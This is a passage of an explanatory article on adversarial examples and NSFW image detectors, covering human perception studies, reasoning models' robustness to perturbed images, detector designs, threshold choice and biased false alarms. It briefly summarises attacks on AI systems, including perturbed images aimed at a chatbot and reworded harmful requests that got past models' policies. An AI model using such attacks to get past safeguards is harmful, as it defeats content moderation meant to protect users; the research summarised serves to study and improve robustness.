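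| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered solid objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the two tests with 48 pictures and 48 labels. Someone guessing at random would match the network about once, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing by this standard. None of the 335 people in the two tests matched the network on even half of the pictures.

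The average still exceeds chance, so people were picking up something. To find out what, Dujmović and colleagues changed the wrong answers people could choose from. One pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labelled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People were given "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could fit an orange curve. Across ten patterns with similarly plausible alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time (chance was 25%). With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. They had probably been ruling out labels that didn't fit a colour or a curve, whereas the network had selected one label out of 1,000.

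The results also depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images that fooled networks, and people did no better than chance on any of them. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalyzed the original data, reports that most people answered "8" for the digits, whatever label the network had given, and that only 8.4% of people were clearly above chance on the static images. This second criticism is less convincing, because each person gave just eight answers, which is too few to detect a modest ability.

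Zhou and Firestone were right that people can often see some resemblance between an image and its wrong label. The reanalysis makes it hard to conclude that people and networks recognize objects the same way. Most of the experiments also couldn't show that people had been fooled, because participants knew from the instructions that the machine gave surprising answers.

### Fifty innocent pictures that look racy

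None of these experiments used pictures that people might mistake for nudity, but an informal test did. Migdał mentored its author and co-wrote the article about it. The test used 50 optical illusions that seem to show something sexual but don't, collected in two or three hours, mostly from a website of illusions and a Reddit forum for such pictures. The author ran them all through eight publicly available detectors, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Clarifai.

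The detectors often disagreed. A picture of a bathing woman fooled some of them, and most flagged a well-known birthday photograph. They also disagreed, as people online had, about an object that could be either a lamp or a bare bottom. The author ranked the pictures from 1 to 50 for each of the eight detectors, then ordered them by median rank. In the pictures near the bottom, the suspicious part tended to be small or abstract.

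Some of the errors had more to do with social rules than with vision. One picture combined a woman's figure with the reflection of a nipple that was presumably a man's. Male and female nipples can look the same, but many people and platforms treat them differently, so a detector would need to determine whose nipple it was.

According to the article, all of these illusions work in two steps. People immediately see a racy picture, then inspect it and realize that the supposed genitals are only a hand or an armpit. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had tweeted that AI could now automate almost anything a normal person can do in under a second. Migdał adapts this claim, saying that AI can also automate almost any mistake a person can make that quickly.

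It is plausible that detectors make the same mistakes as people, but the test doesn't establish it. Nobody measured how long people took to recognize what the pictures really showed, or whether everyone misread them at first. The author chose the pictures because they looked racy, so none of the 400 scores are for innocent pictures that don't look racy. A proper test would include both groups and check whether detectors gave higher scores to the pictures that people misread. The ranking can't show this either, since every detector must rank some picture first, even if its score is low.

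The disagreement between detectors is another reason to doubt that they all reproduce the same human first impression. If they did, mostly the same pictures would probably fool them. A more modest conclusion is that some pictures that briefly fool people also fool some detectors. The sample is far too selective to estimate how often this happens among ordinary uploads.

### What the second look adds

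One advantage people have when they keep looking is feedback within the visual system. The networks used by Elsayed and colleagues passed information in one direction, from pixels to label. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, so later stages of processing can change what earlier stages do. A brief exposure followed by random patterns leaves little time for this feedback. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, several research groups have made networks more robust by adding feedback or sideways connections.

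Recordings from monkeys fit this account. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* reports that direct attacks on the responses of visual neurons misled them about as easily as adversarially trained networks. For example, researchers could alter a picture of a dog so that certain neurons responded as they would to a pressure gauge, though this doesn't mean that the monkey mistook the dog for a gauge. An online commenter pointed to the study's time window of about 100 milliseconds and bet that the animals would get the answer right if they had longer. If so, much of people's robustness may come from what happens after the first wave of neural activity.

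People also move their eyes. Vision is sharp only in roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field and gets steadily blurrier further out. The photographs in the 2018 experiment were 14 degrees wide, and people began each trial looking at the middle, with no time to look directly at the edges. With more time, someone who suspects that a pink shape is an elbow can look along the arm for a hand.

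That check requires knowledge of how bodies and rooms are laid out. An elbow joins a forearm to an upper arm, and a hallway's walls meet the floor and appear to converge in the distance. Veerabadran and colleagues note that typical image classifiers represent depth and separate objects only implicitly, if at all, and that networks designed to represent them tend to be more robust. Training may also matter, since classifiers learn a single task from still photographs, while people use vision for many purposes in a world they can move through.

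Finally, people can notice that one thing resembles another without believing that it is that thing. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that nobody confuses a snakeskin shoe with a snake. The classifiers they studied had to choose the best label from a fixed list, so their output couldn't make this distinction. The golden blob does look more like a bagel than like most other things on the list. Similarly, a detector that returns only an NSFW score can't indicate that a picture resembles a nude but shows a hallway.

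The experiments don't show how much each of these advantages contributes. People with plenty of time might also have weaknesses that nobody has found. The attacks were designed on networks, and researchers can't calculate the gradient of a person's considered judgement. So the evidence shows that people resist the attacks that fool current classifiers, but not that they resist every possible attack.

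### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent AI models write out intermediate steps before answering. This requires more *inference-time compute*, the computation a trained model uses to answer a particular question. The intermediate steps could act as a second look, giving the model a chance to detect that its first answer doesn't fit.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) tested whether models from the company's o1 family resist attacks better when they reason for longer, without being trained against any of the attacks. On many text tasks, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The researchers also gave images to a version of o1 with vision, including unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong and Attack-Bard, a set of perturbed photographs originally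 aimed at Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning generally improved its accuracy on these too.

The improvement on the perturbed images was small, however. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that 46% of attacks succeeded at first and 39% with the most reasoning shown. They suspected that the perturbation had already damaged the information the model had to reason about. To illustrate this, they had three vision-language models describe an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. They then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to pick a label.

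A model with no protection against attacks described the bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. Longer reasoning helped only with this second description, which still contained a bird, and changed Claude's answer from "redshank", a different bird, to "American coot".

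The same pattern appeared in tests on the 200 Attack-Bard pictures. McDonald and colleagues asked some models to describe each picture before choosing from 30 labels. This raised the unprotected model's accuracy on attacked pictures from 38% to 44.5%, and the best-protected model's from 62% to 73%. On clean pictures, both gained more than 10 points. The researchers count only the protected model's gain under attack as statistically significant, but they used a strict 1% threshold. The unprotected model probably improved too, but by less. Two much larger unprotected models gained 0.5 and 5 points in a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels.

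McDonald and colleagues also adversarially trained the image encoder of a reasoning model, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. Long reasoning then produced significant gains, which it hadn't done before. In one example, a picture of a weevil, the original model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout four times but concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer. The adversarially trained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. Reasoning in words can re-examine the encoder's output, but unlike a person's second look, it doesn't necessarily go back to the picture.

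These models are now old, and most were small, but tests from 2026 also give mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that whether explicit reasoning helps on altered inputs depends on the model and the task. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) used pictures such as a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Reasoning made models much better at explaining how an illusion worked, but it had inconsistent effects on how well they detected or described the illusion, and some models, including Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, got worse.

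Models can also misidentify a picture as a familiar type that it resembles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ullman drew lines that resembled the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make two equal lines seem unequal. The lines in his drawings were measurably unequal, but models still identified them as an illusion.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet models with and without reasoning. Even after the researchers told the models the true answer, between 71% and 89% of their answers followed the illusion. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the questions asked about appearance, and people also continue to see an illusion after someone explains it. A more informative test is whether the answers depended on the parts of the drawing that cause the illusion.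 By that test, with the true answer again provided, Haiku responded to 6 of 25 illusions without reasoning and 14 with it, while Sonnet went from 13 to 16. Reasoning seems to have made the answers depend more on the picture, especially for Haiku. Simply warning the models not to be fooled reduced illusion answers, most strongly when the models reasoned.

Letting a model return to the image is a closer equivalent of eye movements. Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave a vision-language model tools to crop an image, draw lines on it and compare regions side by side, with each result returned as a new image for the model to inspect. The tools were meant to counter a strong tendency to call every illusion real, even in altered pictures where it no longer was. The model could place lines with pixel accuracy and still reach the wrong conclusion, so better evidence did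 not guarantee a correct answer.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that extra reasoning worked best where the right answer was unambiguous, as in arithmetic. It helped much less when attackers reworded harmful requests, because the models' policies often didn't clearly forbid the new wording and even human judges struggled to agree. This result may matter more for NSFW detection. A longer look can settle whether a picture shows a hallway, but if people disagree about whether a painted nude is acceptable, a model could study the painting closely and still have no clear rule to apply.

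## How an NSFW detector turns a picture into a decision

Somebody has to decide what counts as NSFW before a detector can look for it. In the 1990s, researchers wrote the rule by hand, as a description of skin and limbs. Later, engineers trained networks to infer it from labelled photographs, or drew up lists of body parts and concepts. Now they can also give a vision-language model the moderation policy in plain English.

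### Skin first, then limbs

*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) presented an early nude detector, which *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (Forsyth and Fleck, 1999) later described in full. The researchers worked out what a picture of a naked person should contain and turned that into two stages of rules, without using a neural network.

The first stage looks for skin. Skin gets its colour from blood, which is red, and melanin, which is yellow and brown, so its hues fall within a limited range. Skin is also fairly smooth. The program marks a pixel as skin if its colour is in the right range and the brightness around it varies little. Extra melanin makes skin yellower and more saturated, so the permitted hues shift with the saturation. If the marked areas cover less than 30% of the picture, the program stops and reports no nude.

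The second stage tries to assemble a body. It finds edges within the skin areas, pairs roughly parallel edges into strips, and joins strips of similar width into limbs. Then it looks for two limbs that could meet at a hip or shoulder, or for a trunk with two thighs. Rules based on the skeleton exclude impossible arrangements. If the program can build at least one acceptable group, it reports a nude.

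On 565 nudes and 4,289 other pictures, the skin stage alone marked 79% of the nudes and 11% of the rest. Adding the second stage reduced these shares to 43% and 4%. The remaining false alarms included wood, bread and off-white walls, so this program might also have marked the hallway photograph as a nude. The program did worst on a stock-photo collection of desserts, where it marked 12 of the 20 pictures sampled as nudes.

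The rules don't test whether a person is naked or only scantily clad, a check Forsyth and Fleck left to future work. They chose nudes partly because such pictures produce "strong cultural responses", but their program measures only colour, texture and geometry.

### One number from a trained network

In 2016 Yahoo released *open nsfw*, a network that takes an image and returns a single score from 0 to 1. Jay Mahadeokar, Sachin Farfade and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, then trained it further on NSFW and acceptable images labelled by editors. They kept those images private, along with nearly all details about them.

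The engineers describe a score below 0.2 as probably safe and one above 0.8 as very probably NSFW, and they recommend human moderators for borderline cases. They acknowledge that "NSFW" is subjective and that a picture may be objectionable in one context and suitable in another, so they limited the detector to pornographic images, leaving out cartoons, sketches and violence.

Nobody wrote down what the network should look for, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it relies on. In Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity*, Ryan Compton tries several methods on an early version of the company's detector. One is to run small overlapping windows of a photograph through the network and average the scores at each pixel. Windows full of skin tended to score high. Another is to make an occlusion map by covering one patch at a time and scoring the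 rest of the picture. If covering a patch makes the NSFW score drop sharply, the network was relying on that patch. Both methods work even on a detector whose inner workings are secret, but the maps they produce are blurry.

Compton traced the network's output back to the pixels to find changes that would make the network rate a photograph as more pornographic. The network associated red lips and navels with NSFW. Compton explains that the acceptable training pictures probably included too few of them. The test set of 428,271 images had the same gap, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem. The toy network learned a similar shortcut with the stars and moons. On hardcore pictures, the detector responded to genitals, nipples and buttocks, so it had learned the intended features as well. Compton shows only a handful of pictures, too few to tell how often lips or navels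 caused a false alarm.

In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Gabriel Goh used an image generator instead of photographs. The generator makes pictures from a list of numbers, and Goh adjusted the numbers step by step to raise open_nsfw's score. The generator kept the results looking somewhat like natural images. The highest-scoring pictures were plainly pornographic.

When Goh pushed the score down instead, the pictures filled with hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. The network computes one value for "NSFW" and another for "acceptable", and softmax combines them into the score. The "acceptable" value apparently responds to countryside, probably because the acceptable training images contained a lot of it. A very low score can therefore reflect the presence of scenery as well as the absence of nudity.

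Goh also generated pictures that raised both the NSFW score and a second network's score for a scene such as a beach, a canyon or a concert. Open_nsfw scored most of them close to 1, but while some were explicit, others looked like innocent scenes. Goh doesn't consider them adversarial examples as such, because the sexual elements are really there and viewers can't unsee them after noticing them. Unlike with the hallway photograph, the innocent reading comes first. Whether the high score is a mistake depends on what the label is supposed to cover. Someone listing the objects in the picture might write only "canyon", but someone who had noticed the sexual elements might still not want it on an office screen.

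For comparison, Goh included scenes labelled safe. The five beaches among them scored 0.04 or less, but the five deserts scored between 0.06 and 0.9. Sand may explain the deserts' higher scores, since it also passed Forsyth and Fleck's skin filter, but five synthetic pictures are not much evidence.

### What the labels ask for

An operator can't see from a single score what caused it. NudeNet, an open-source program from notAI-tech, instead returns a list of body parts, each with a label, a score and a box marking its position. It has 18 labels, ranging from faces, feet and armpits to genitals, and most parts have separate labels for exposed and covered. The operator decides which labels matter. For example, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) counted only exposed genitals and let other provocative pictures pass. Exposed male and female breasts have different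 labels, so NudeNet has to solve the problem of the reflected nipple in Migdał's collection.

Hive publishes far more detailed definitions for its commercial detector, which scores each picture separately on many groups of labels. Some of the main ones are:

| Label | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| General NSFW | Visible genitals, buttocks or female nipples; sex acts; sex toys; textbook drawings of genitals | Unclothed mannequins |
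| General suggestive | Underwear, swimwear, shirtless men, kissing with visible tongue | Leggings and yoga pants |
| Realistic NSFW | Nudity in photographs; nude doodles and graffiti | Classical paintings and sculptures; medical diagrams |
| Undressed | A naked person whose pose or hands hide everything | A person in a tightly wrapped towel |
| Sexual intent | Sex acts hidden by blurring or stickers; sexual poses | Exposed body parts in a picture that is not pornographic in origin |

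Hive also provides a heat map of the body. A picture is NSFW if it shows a red area, suggestive if it shows yellow but no red, and clean if it shows only green. The clothing labels are just as specific. A miniskirt has to end above the mid-thigh, and a ballet leotard does not count as a bodysuit. Someone applying these definitions has to look for anatomy, garments and acts, but does not have to consider how the picture makes them feel.

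Hive's definitions still include a few words about viewers' reactions. Hive describes the suggestive label as covering subject matter that "can be considered sexually suggestive or inappropriate", without specifying by whom, and the undressed label as covering pictures "racier" than some others. In Hive's case these words make little difference, because a list of contents follows. A shirtless man counts as suggestive whether or not anybody finds him so. Hive's staff in effect predicted once, for everyone, which contents people would react to, so labellers only have to record the contents.

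Other companies have left more to the labeller's judgment. An older version of Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* had categories for "suggestive" necklines and shorts, and notAI-tech once described a NudeNet label as "Provocative, but covered". Without further instructions, two people could easily disagree about which necklines are suggestive. Hive's sexual-intent label poses a different problem because it includes close-ups of faces from pornography, and the pixels may not show where a close-up came from.

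One well-known classifier, Q16, learned from viewers' judgements. According to Schramowski and colleagues, people rated photographs from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy), and Q16 learned to classify those with an average below 2.5 as inappropriate. A moral rating is closer to a feeling than a list of visible body parts is, though it isn't the same thing. The rated photographs included almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 performs poorly on it, and researchers often run NudeNet alongside. Q16's results are therefore little evidence of how well a nudity detector trained on viewers' ratings would work.

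### Closeness to a list of concepts

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, comes with a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it. The filter uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a program can measure how close any picture is to any phrase. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

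The filter compares each picture with 20 concepts, including "nude" and "sex", according to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*. A reimplementation, Bumblebee's *safety checker*, divides them into 17 unsafe concepts and three sensitive ones. If v is the picture's embedding, c is the embedding of an unsafe concept and τ is that concept's own threshold, the filter blocks the picture when

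cos(v, c) − τ + a > 0

for at least one unsafe concept. The adjustment a is normally zero but rises to 0.01 if the picture is too close to a sensitive concept. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept with a threshold of 0.20. It normally passes, since the left side is −0.005. If it also matches a sensitive concept, the left side becomes 0.005 and the filter blocks it.

This design can detect a new concept without new labelled pictures, but somebody has to choose the concepts and set their thresholds by hand. The developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, as they explain in *Add safety module functionality to readme*. Users could not check what the filter treated as NSFW while the concepts were secret, though several later became public.

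LAION, which publishes image datasets, uses a hybrid detector. The detector also computes a CLIP embedding, but passes it to a small network trained on labelled examples instead of comparing it with a list of phrases.

### A policy in plain language

A vision-language model can follow a written policy and label a picture "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a reason. Qu and colleagues tested three sets of instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4V, using pictures from 11 categories of unsafe content. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number and is 1 for a perfect detector. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when simply asked to classify the picture, 0.68 when also given definitions, and 0.71 when given definitions and told to forget its own. The model evidently already had its own idea of "unsafe", which differed slightly from the researchers'.

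Real policies are much longer than these instructions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. They gave the Bluesky policy to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and asked which of its 177 rules supported each decision on posts that Bluesky had already flagged. Each model cited only about half of the rules. The models usually agreed, but Qwen labelled some adult pictures "porn" that Gemma labelled "sexual", and in such cases they tended to cite different rules. A cited rule gives a reviewer something to check, though it may not be what produced the answer.

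*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the policy they are given by pairing each of 265 images with several policies. A medical policy might permit nudity in an educational picture, for example, while a family policy would block it. All but three of the images had to pass under some policies and fail under others, so recognizing nudity wasn't enough to make the right decision.

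The researchers separated facts from rules when preparing the correct answers. Three models recorded what each image contained, such as exposed genitals or a medical setting, and the researchers took the majority answer as fact. A simple program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. Even the list of facts included "sexual suggestion", which is hard to define without imagining a viewer.

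On Song and colleagues' main score, a model earns credit only when it correctly changes its answer for the same image between policies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. SafeGuard-VL, which *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduced specifically to judge images against a supplied policy, scored only 4.0.

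The researchers' small model scored 72.1, but half the test used policies from the same family as those it was trained on. On unfamiliar policies, it still changed its answers correctly more often than Gemini but had lower ordinary accuracy (69.9% against 78.3%). People got about 89% right. Newer general models may well do better, but many of the models tested could recognize risky content and had not learned to apply different rules to it.

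### What platforms and developers use in 2026

Bluesky is unusually easy to study because it publishes its moderation labels. Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky uses Hive to assign its porn, sexual and nudity labels automatically, while human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. At least one sizeable platform therefore still relies on a classifier that labels sexual images by what they show.

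Cost is one reason not to send everything to a large model. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 each time they ran Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts. They also collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, about 3.7 million a day, and checking them all at those prices would cost roughly $24,000 to $46,000 a day. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own computers, handled about 49 posts with pictures per minute, so keeping up would take around 50 copies running continuously. That is affordable for a large company, but a small classifier is far cheaper.

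*SafeVision* (2025) described a choice between large models that were too slow and expensive for mass filtering and small ones that often did worse than ordinary classifiers. *KidsNanny* (2026), a system for protecting children online, combines the two approaches. It starts with a classifier and an object detector, then adds a second stage that reasons about context. Its developers compared it with several open detectors, including NudeNet and the single-score classifiers from Falconsai and Freepik, so the older designs are still available and used, at least as benchmarks.

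AI developers are adopting moderators that read policies. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) present NVIDIA's version in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. It has 4 billion adjustable weights, which is small for a vision-language model. It judges a user's request, any image and the assistant's reply together, and it accepts custom policies. The researchers suggest using it as a first line of defence and saving its written reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

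### Where to put the threshold

A detector's score becomes a decision only when an operator sets a threshold, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare NSFW images are. Suppose a site receives one million images, of which 1% are NSFW, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of both NSFW and acceptable images. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 NSFW images and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable images, so only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are correct. If each flag took ten seconds to review, checking them all would take about 164 hours, and reviewers would spend most of that time on acceptable images.

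The share of flags that are right is called precision. If p is the share of images that are NSFW, h the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of acceptable images it flags, then

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

If half the images were NSFW, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. In 1999, Forsyth and Fleck's program had a precision of 57% on test pictures of which nearly 12% were nudes. If only 1% had been nudes, its precision would have been about 9%. Forsyth and Fleck preferred to report that the program was about ten times more likely to mark a nude than another picture, because this ratio doesn't depend on the share of nudes.

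Majumdar and colleagues' results show the same effect with a modern model. When Gemini 3.5 applied the full Bluesky policy to random posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe in some way, 55% of its flags were right. Among posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% of which were unsafe, 88% of Gemini's flags were right. The two sets also contained different kinds of posts, so the difference in the share of unsafe posts may not explain the whole gap.

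Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. In the following table, the middle row repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector.

| Threshold | NSFW images caught | NSFW images missed | Acceptable images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 198,000 | 5% |
| Middle | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 16% |
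| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |

The best row depends on the operator. Forsyth and Fleck imagined a manager who only wanted to know if a steady stream of offensive pictures was coming through an office connection. Catching half of them would be enough, while frequent false alarms would make the tool a nuisance. A children's site might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag an image whenever the probability that it is NSFW exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 9, the threshold is 10%.

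A score of 0.10 may not mean a probability of 10%. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of NSFW and acceptable images, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1. On a site where acceptable images outnumber NSFW ones by 99 to 1, the odds fall to 19 to 99, and the true probability is about 16%. A high score also doesn't mean that a picture is especially explicit. Hive describes its scores as the model's certainty that a picture fits the definition, so an ordinary swimsuit can score 0.99 for "swimwear". But the open_nsfw team suggested sorting middling scores into different levels of NSFW, which treats the model's uncertainty about a picture as a sign that the picture is mild.

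Mahadeokar and colleagues advise developers to collect test images that fit their own definition of "safe" and use the results to choose a threshold. A vision-language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of its policy can have a similar effect. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to the label descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts.

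## False alarms and misses in NSFW detection

A detector will misclassify some pictures wherever its operator sets the threshold. Artists, journalists and researchers have collected many of these pictures, and their similarities often indicate which feature caused the error. In other cases, the detector gave the label its builders wanted, and people call it an error because they disagree with that choice.

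### Abstract prints that score as nudity

The artist Tom White makes abstract ink prints that look harmless to people. In 2018 Tumblr's filter flagged one of them, *Mustard Dream*, as adult content, and Amazon's detector scored it 92.4% for "explicit nudity". *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* (Bailey, 2018) reports that White compared *Mustard Dream* with 20,000 prints from the Museum of Modern Art and found that Google's and Amazon's detectors would block it before any of the museum's prints. Mel Ramos's *Tobacco Rose* came second. Google, Amazon and Yahoo all scored another of White's prints, *Pitch Dream*, as adult or explicit.

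White made the prints to get this reaction. His program uses networks trained on adult photographs to guide each drawing, so the drawing keeps what the networks respond to and loses most of what a person would recognize. The prints are adversarial examples, although they didn't start as photographs and had no perturbation budget. White says the technique usually works on networks with other designs too. The companies' detectors have probably learned similar non-robust features from similar pictures.

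People may also see a faint resemblance. Bailey jokes about the curves in *Pitch Dream*, and participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiments could often pick the label a network had given an abstract pattern. Bailey reports no test of whether people could do the same with White's prints.

### Nudes in art and medicine

White designed his prints to score highly, so they don't show how often detectors flag pictures made for other reasons. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured this for artistic nudes in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. They ran three public detectors on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and on 143 contemporary works that platforms, mostly Instagram and Facebook, had censored. For comparison, they added 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

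| Detector | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Yahoo's open_nsfw | 47.9% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble | 21.5% | 7.4% | 27.8% |

Bumble's detector flagged the least art, but mainly because it was more permissive about nudity in general.

Riccio and colleagues treat every artistic nude as safe, so any flag on one counts as a false alarm. Hive's definitions exempt classical paintings but not nude photographs, and about two thirds of the 143 censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. Some of the flags would therefore be correct under a content policy like Hive's. The works are also unusually hard cases, because a platform had already censored each one.

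Style seems to matter too. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are more stylized.

The researchers then retrained the detectors, using WikiArt nudes as safe examples and the Reddit pictures as unsafe ones. On new pictures from the same two sources, all three detectors got more than 95% right. But they passed only about 60% of the censored art, and Bumble's detector fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. The retraining probably taught them a shortcut. If most of the safe examples were paintings and most of the unsafe ones were photographs, a detector could do well by telling paintings from photographs, but it would then fail on artistic photographs.

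A different method, using CLIP, worked better on art. It compared each picture with five phrases for pornography and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity". It passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but missed 17.2% of the pornography. Most of the misses showed women in refined poses and lighting, so the method may have been responding partly to a polished look. Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information alone doesn't seem to be enough for this task. But CLIP too had only the pixels to distinguish one picture from another, because the phrases were the same for every picture. Pixels can't reliably show a picture's purpose, which matters if pornography means material intended to arouse.

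The picture's purpose also mattered in a case about breast cancer. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an Instagram picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the post's removal was entirely automated, and the company restored it after the Board took up the case (the decision is available on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law). The rules allowed nipples for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness. The system correctly detected nipples but failed to apply this exception, even though the title on the picture stated its purpose.

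Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* explains that the Board recommended better detection of pictures with text on them. Meta says that during 30 days in 2023, 2,500 posts went to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically because of improvements of this kind.

Two Guardian journalists found similar problems with commercial detectors in an investigation also published by the Pulitzer Center as *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). They tested a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination. Google gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Amazon labelled it "explicit nudity", and Microsoft was 82% confident that it was "explicitly sexual in nature". Amazon's label could fairly describe a bare breast, but Microsoft's is wrong about what is happening in the picture. The services also gave racy, nude or explicit labels to some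 pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian who photographs pregnancy and breastfeeding and depends on Instagram for her business.

### Women's bodies and men's

The same investigation compared pictures of women and men. Microsoft's detector gave a photograph of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, and one of two men in underwear 14%. Photographs of different people can differ in many ways, so Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, tested the detector on himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was merely next to him. His body hadn't changed, so the detector was evidently responding to the bra.

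This comparison used only a few pictures of one man. It is cleaner than the first, but it doesn't show which scores were wrong. Hive counts both underwear and shirtless men as suggestive, so by its definitions the low scores for men would be the errors. "Racy" has no agreed definition, as the researcher Abeba Birhane told the Guardian. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that straight men had labelled the training pictures and had found women exercising racier than men exercising. That is a guess, but it illustrates how one group's reactions could become part of a label that affects everyone else. Microsoft replied that its initial checks did not suggest a higher rate of false alarms for women.

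A larger audit did find a higher rate, in different detectors. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three programs that AI developers have used to clean up datasets or generated images: LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion filter and a convolutional network. The researchers ran them on about 23,000 pictures of people that they treated as safe, half from a varied web collection and half from a collection of everyday scenes.

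LAION's detector flagged 18.5% of the web pictures of women and 0.7% of the web pictures of men. For everyday scenes, the figures were 5.1% and 0.8%. The convolutional network also flagged women more often, but at much lower rates, with 1.2% against 0.2% on the web pictures. The Stable Diffusion filter had a gap of 1.4 percentage points on the web pictures and almost none on everyday scenes.

Some of this gap may come from differences between the pictures, because the audit didn't match women and men for clothing or pose, and web pictures of women may show more skin. The gap was indeed larger for the web pictures than for the everyday scenes. But Leu and colleagues looked through the flagged pictures and found that most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera.

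For more direct evidence, the researchers mapped which pixels mattered by masking random parts of each picture and recording how LAION's score changed. The detector relied mostly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face even though a man beside her was much more exposed. Compton had already found that Clarifai's early detector responded to red lips. If women's faces are much more common in pornographic training pictures than in acceptable ones, a woman's face would help predict the label, but the audit couldn't check this against the training data.

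The other detectors had different triggers. The convolutional network often flagged hands and people eating. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, and it was the only one of the three to flag pictures containing only food. Leu and colleagues suspect that some concepts on the filter's list are close to shapes like these.

All three also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, though the audit had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. Two had their highest false-alarm rate for pictures of children, often babies in nappies. The third, LAION's, had its highest rate, 12.3%, for pictures of people aged 15 to 29.

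### What detectors miss

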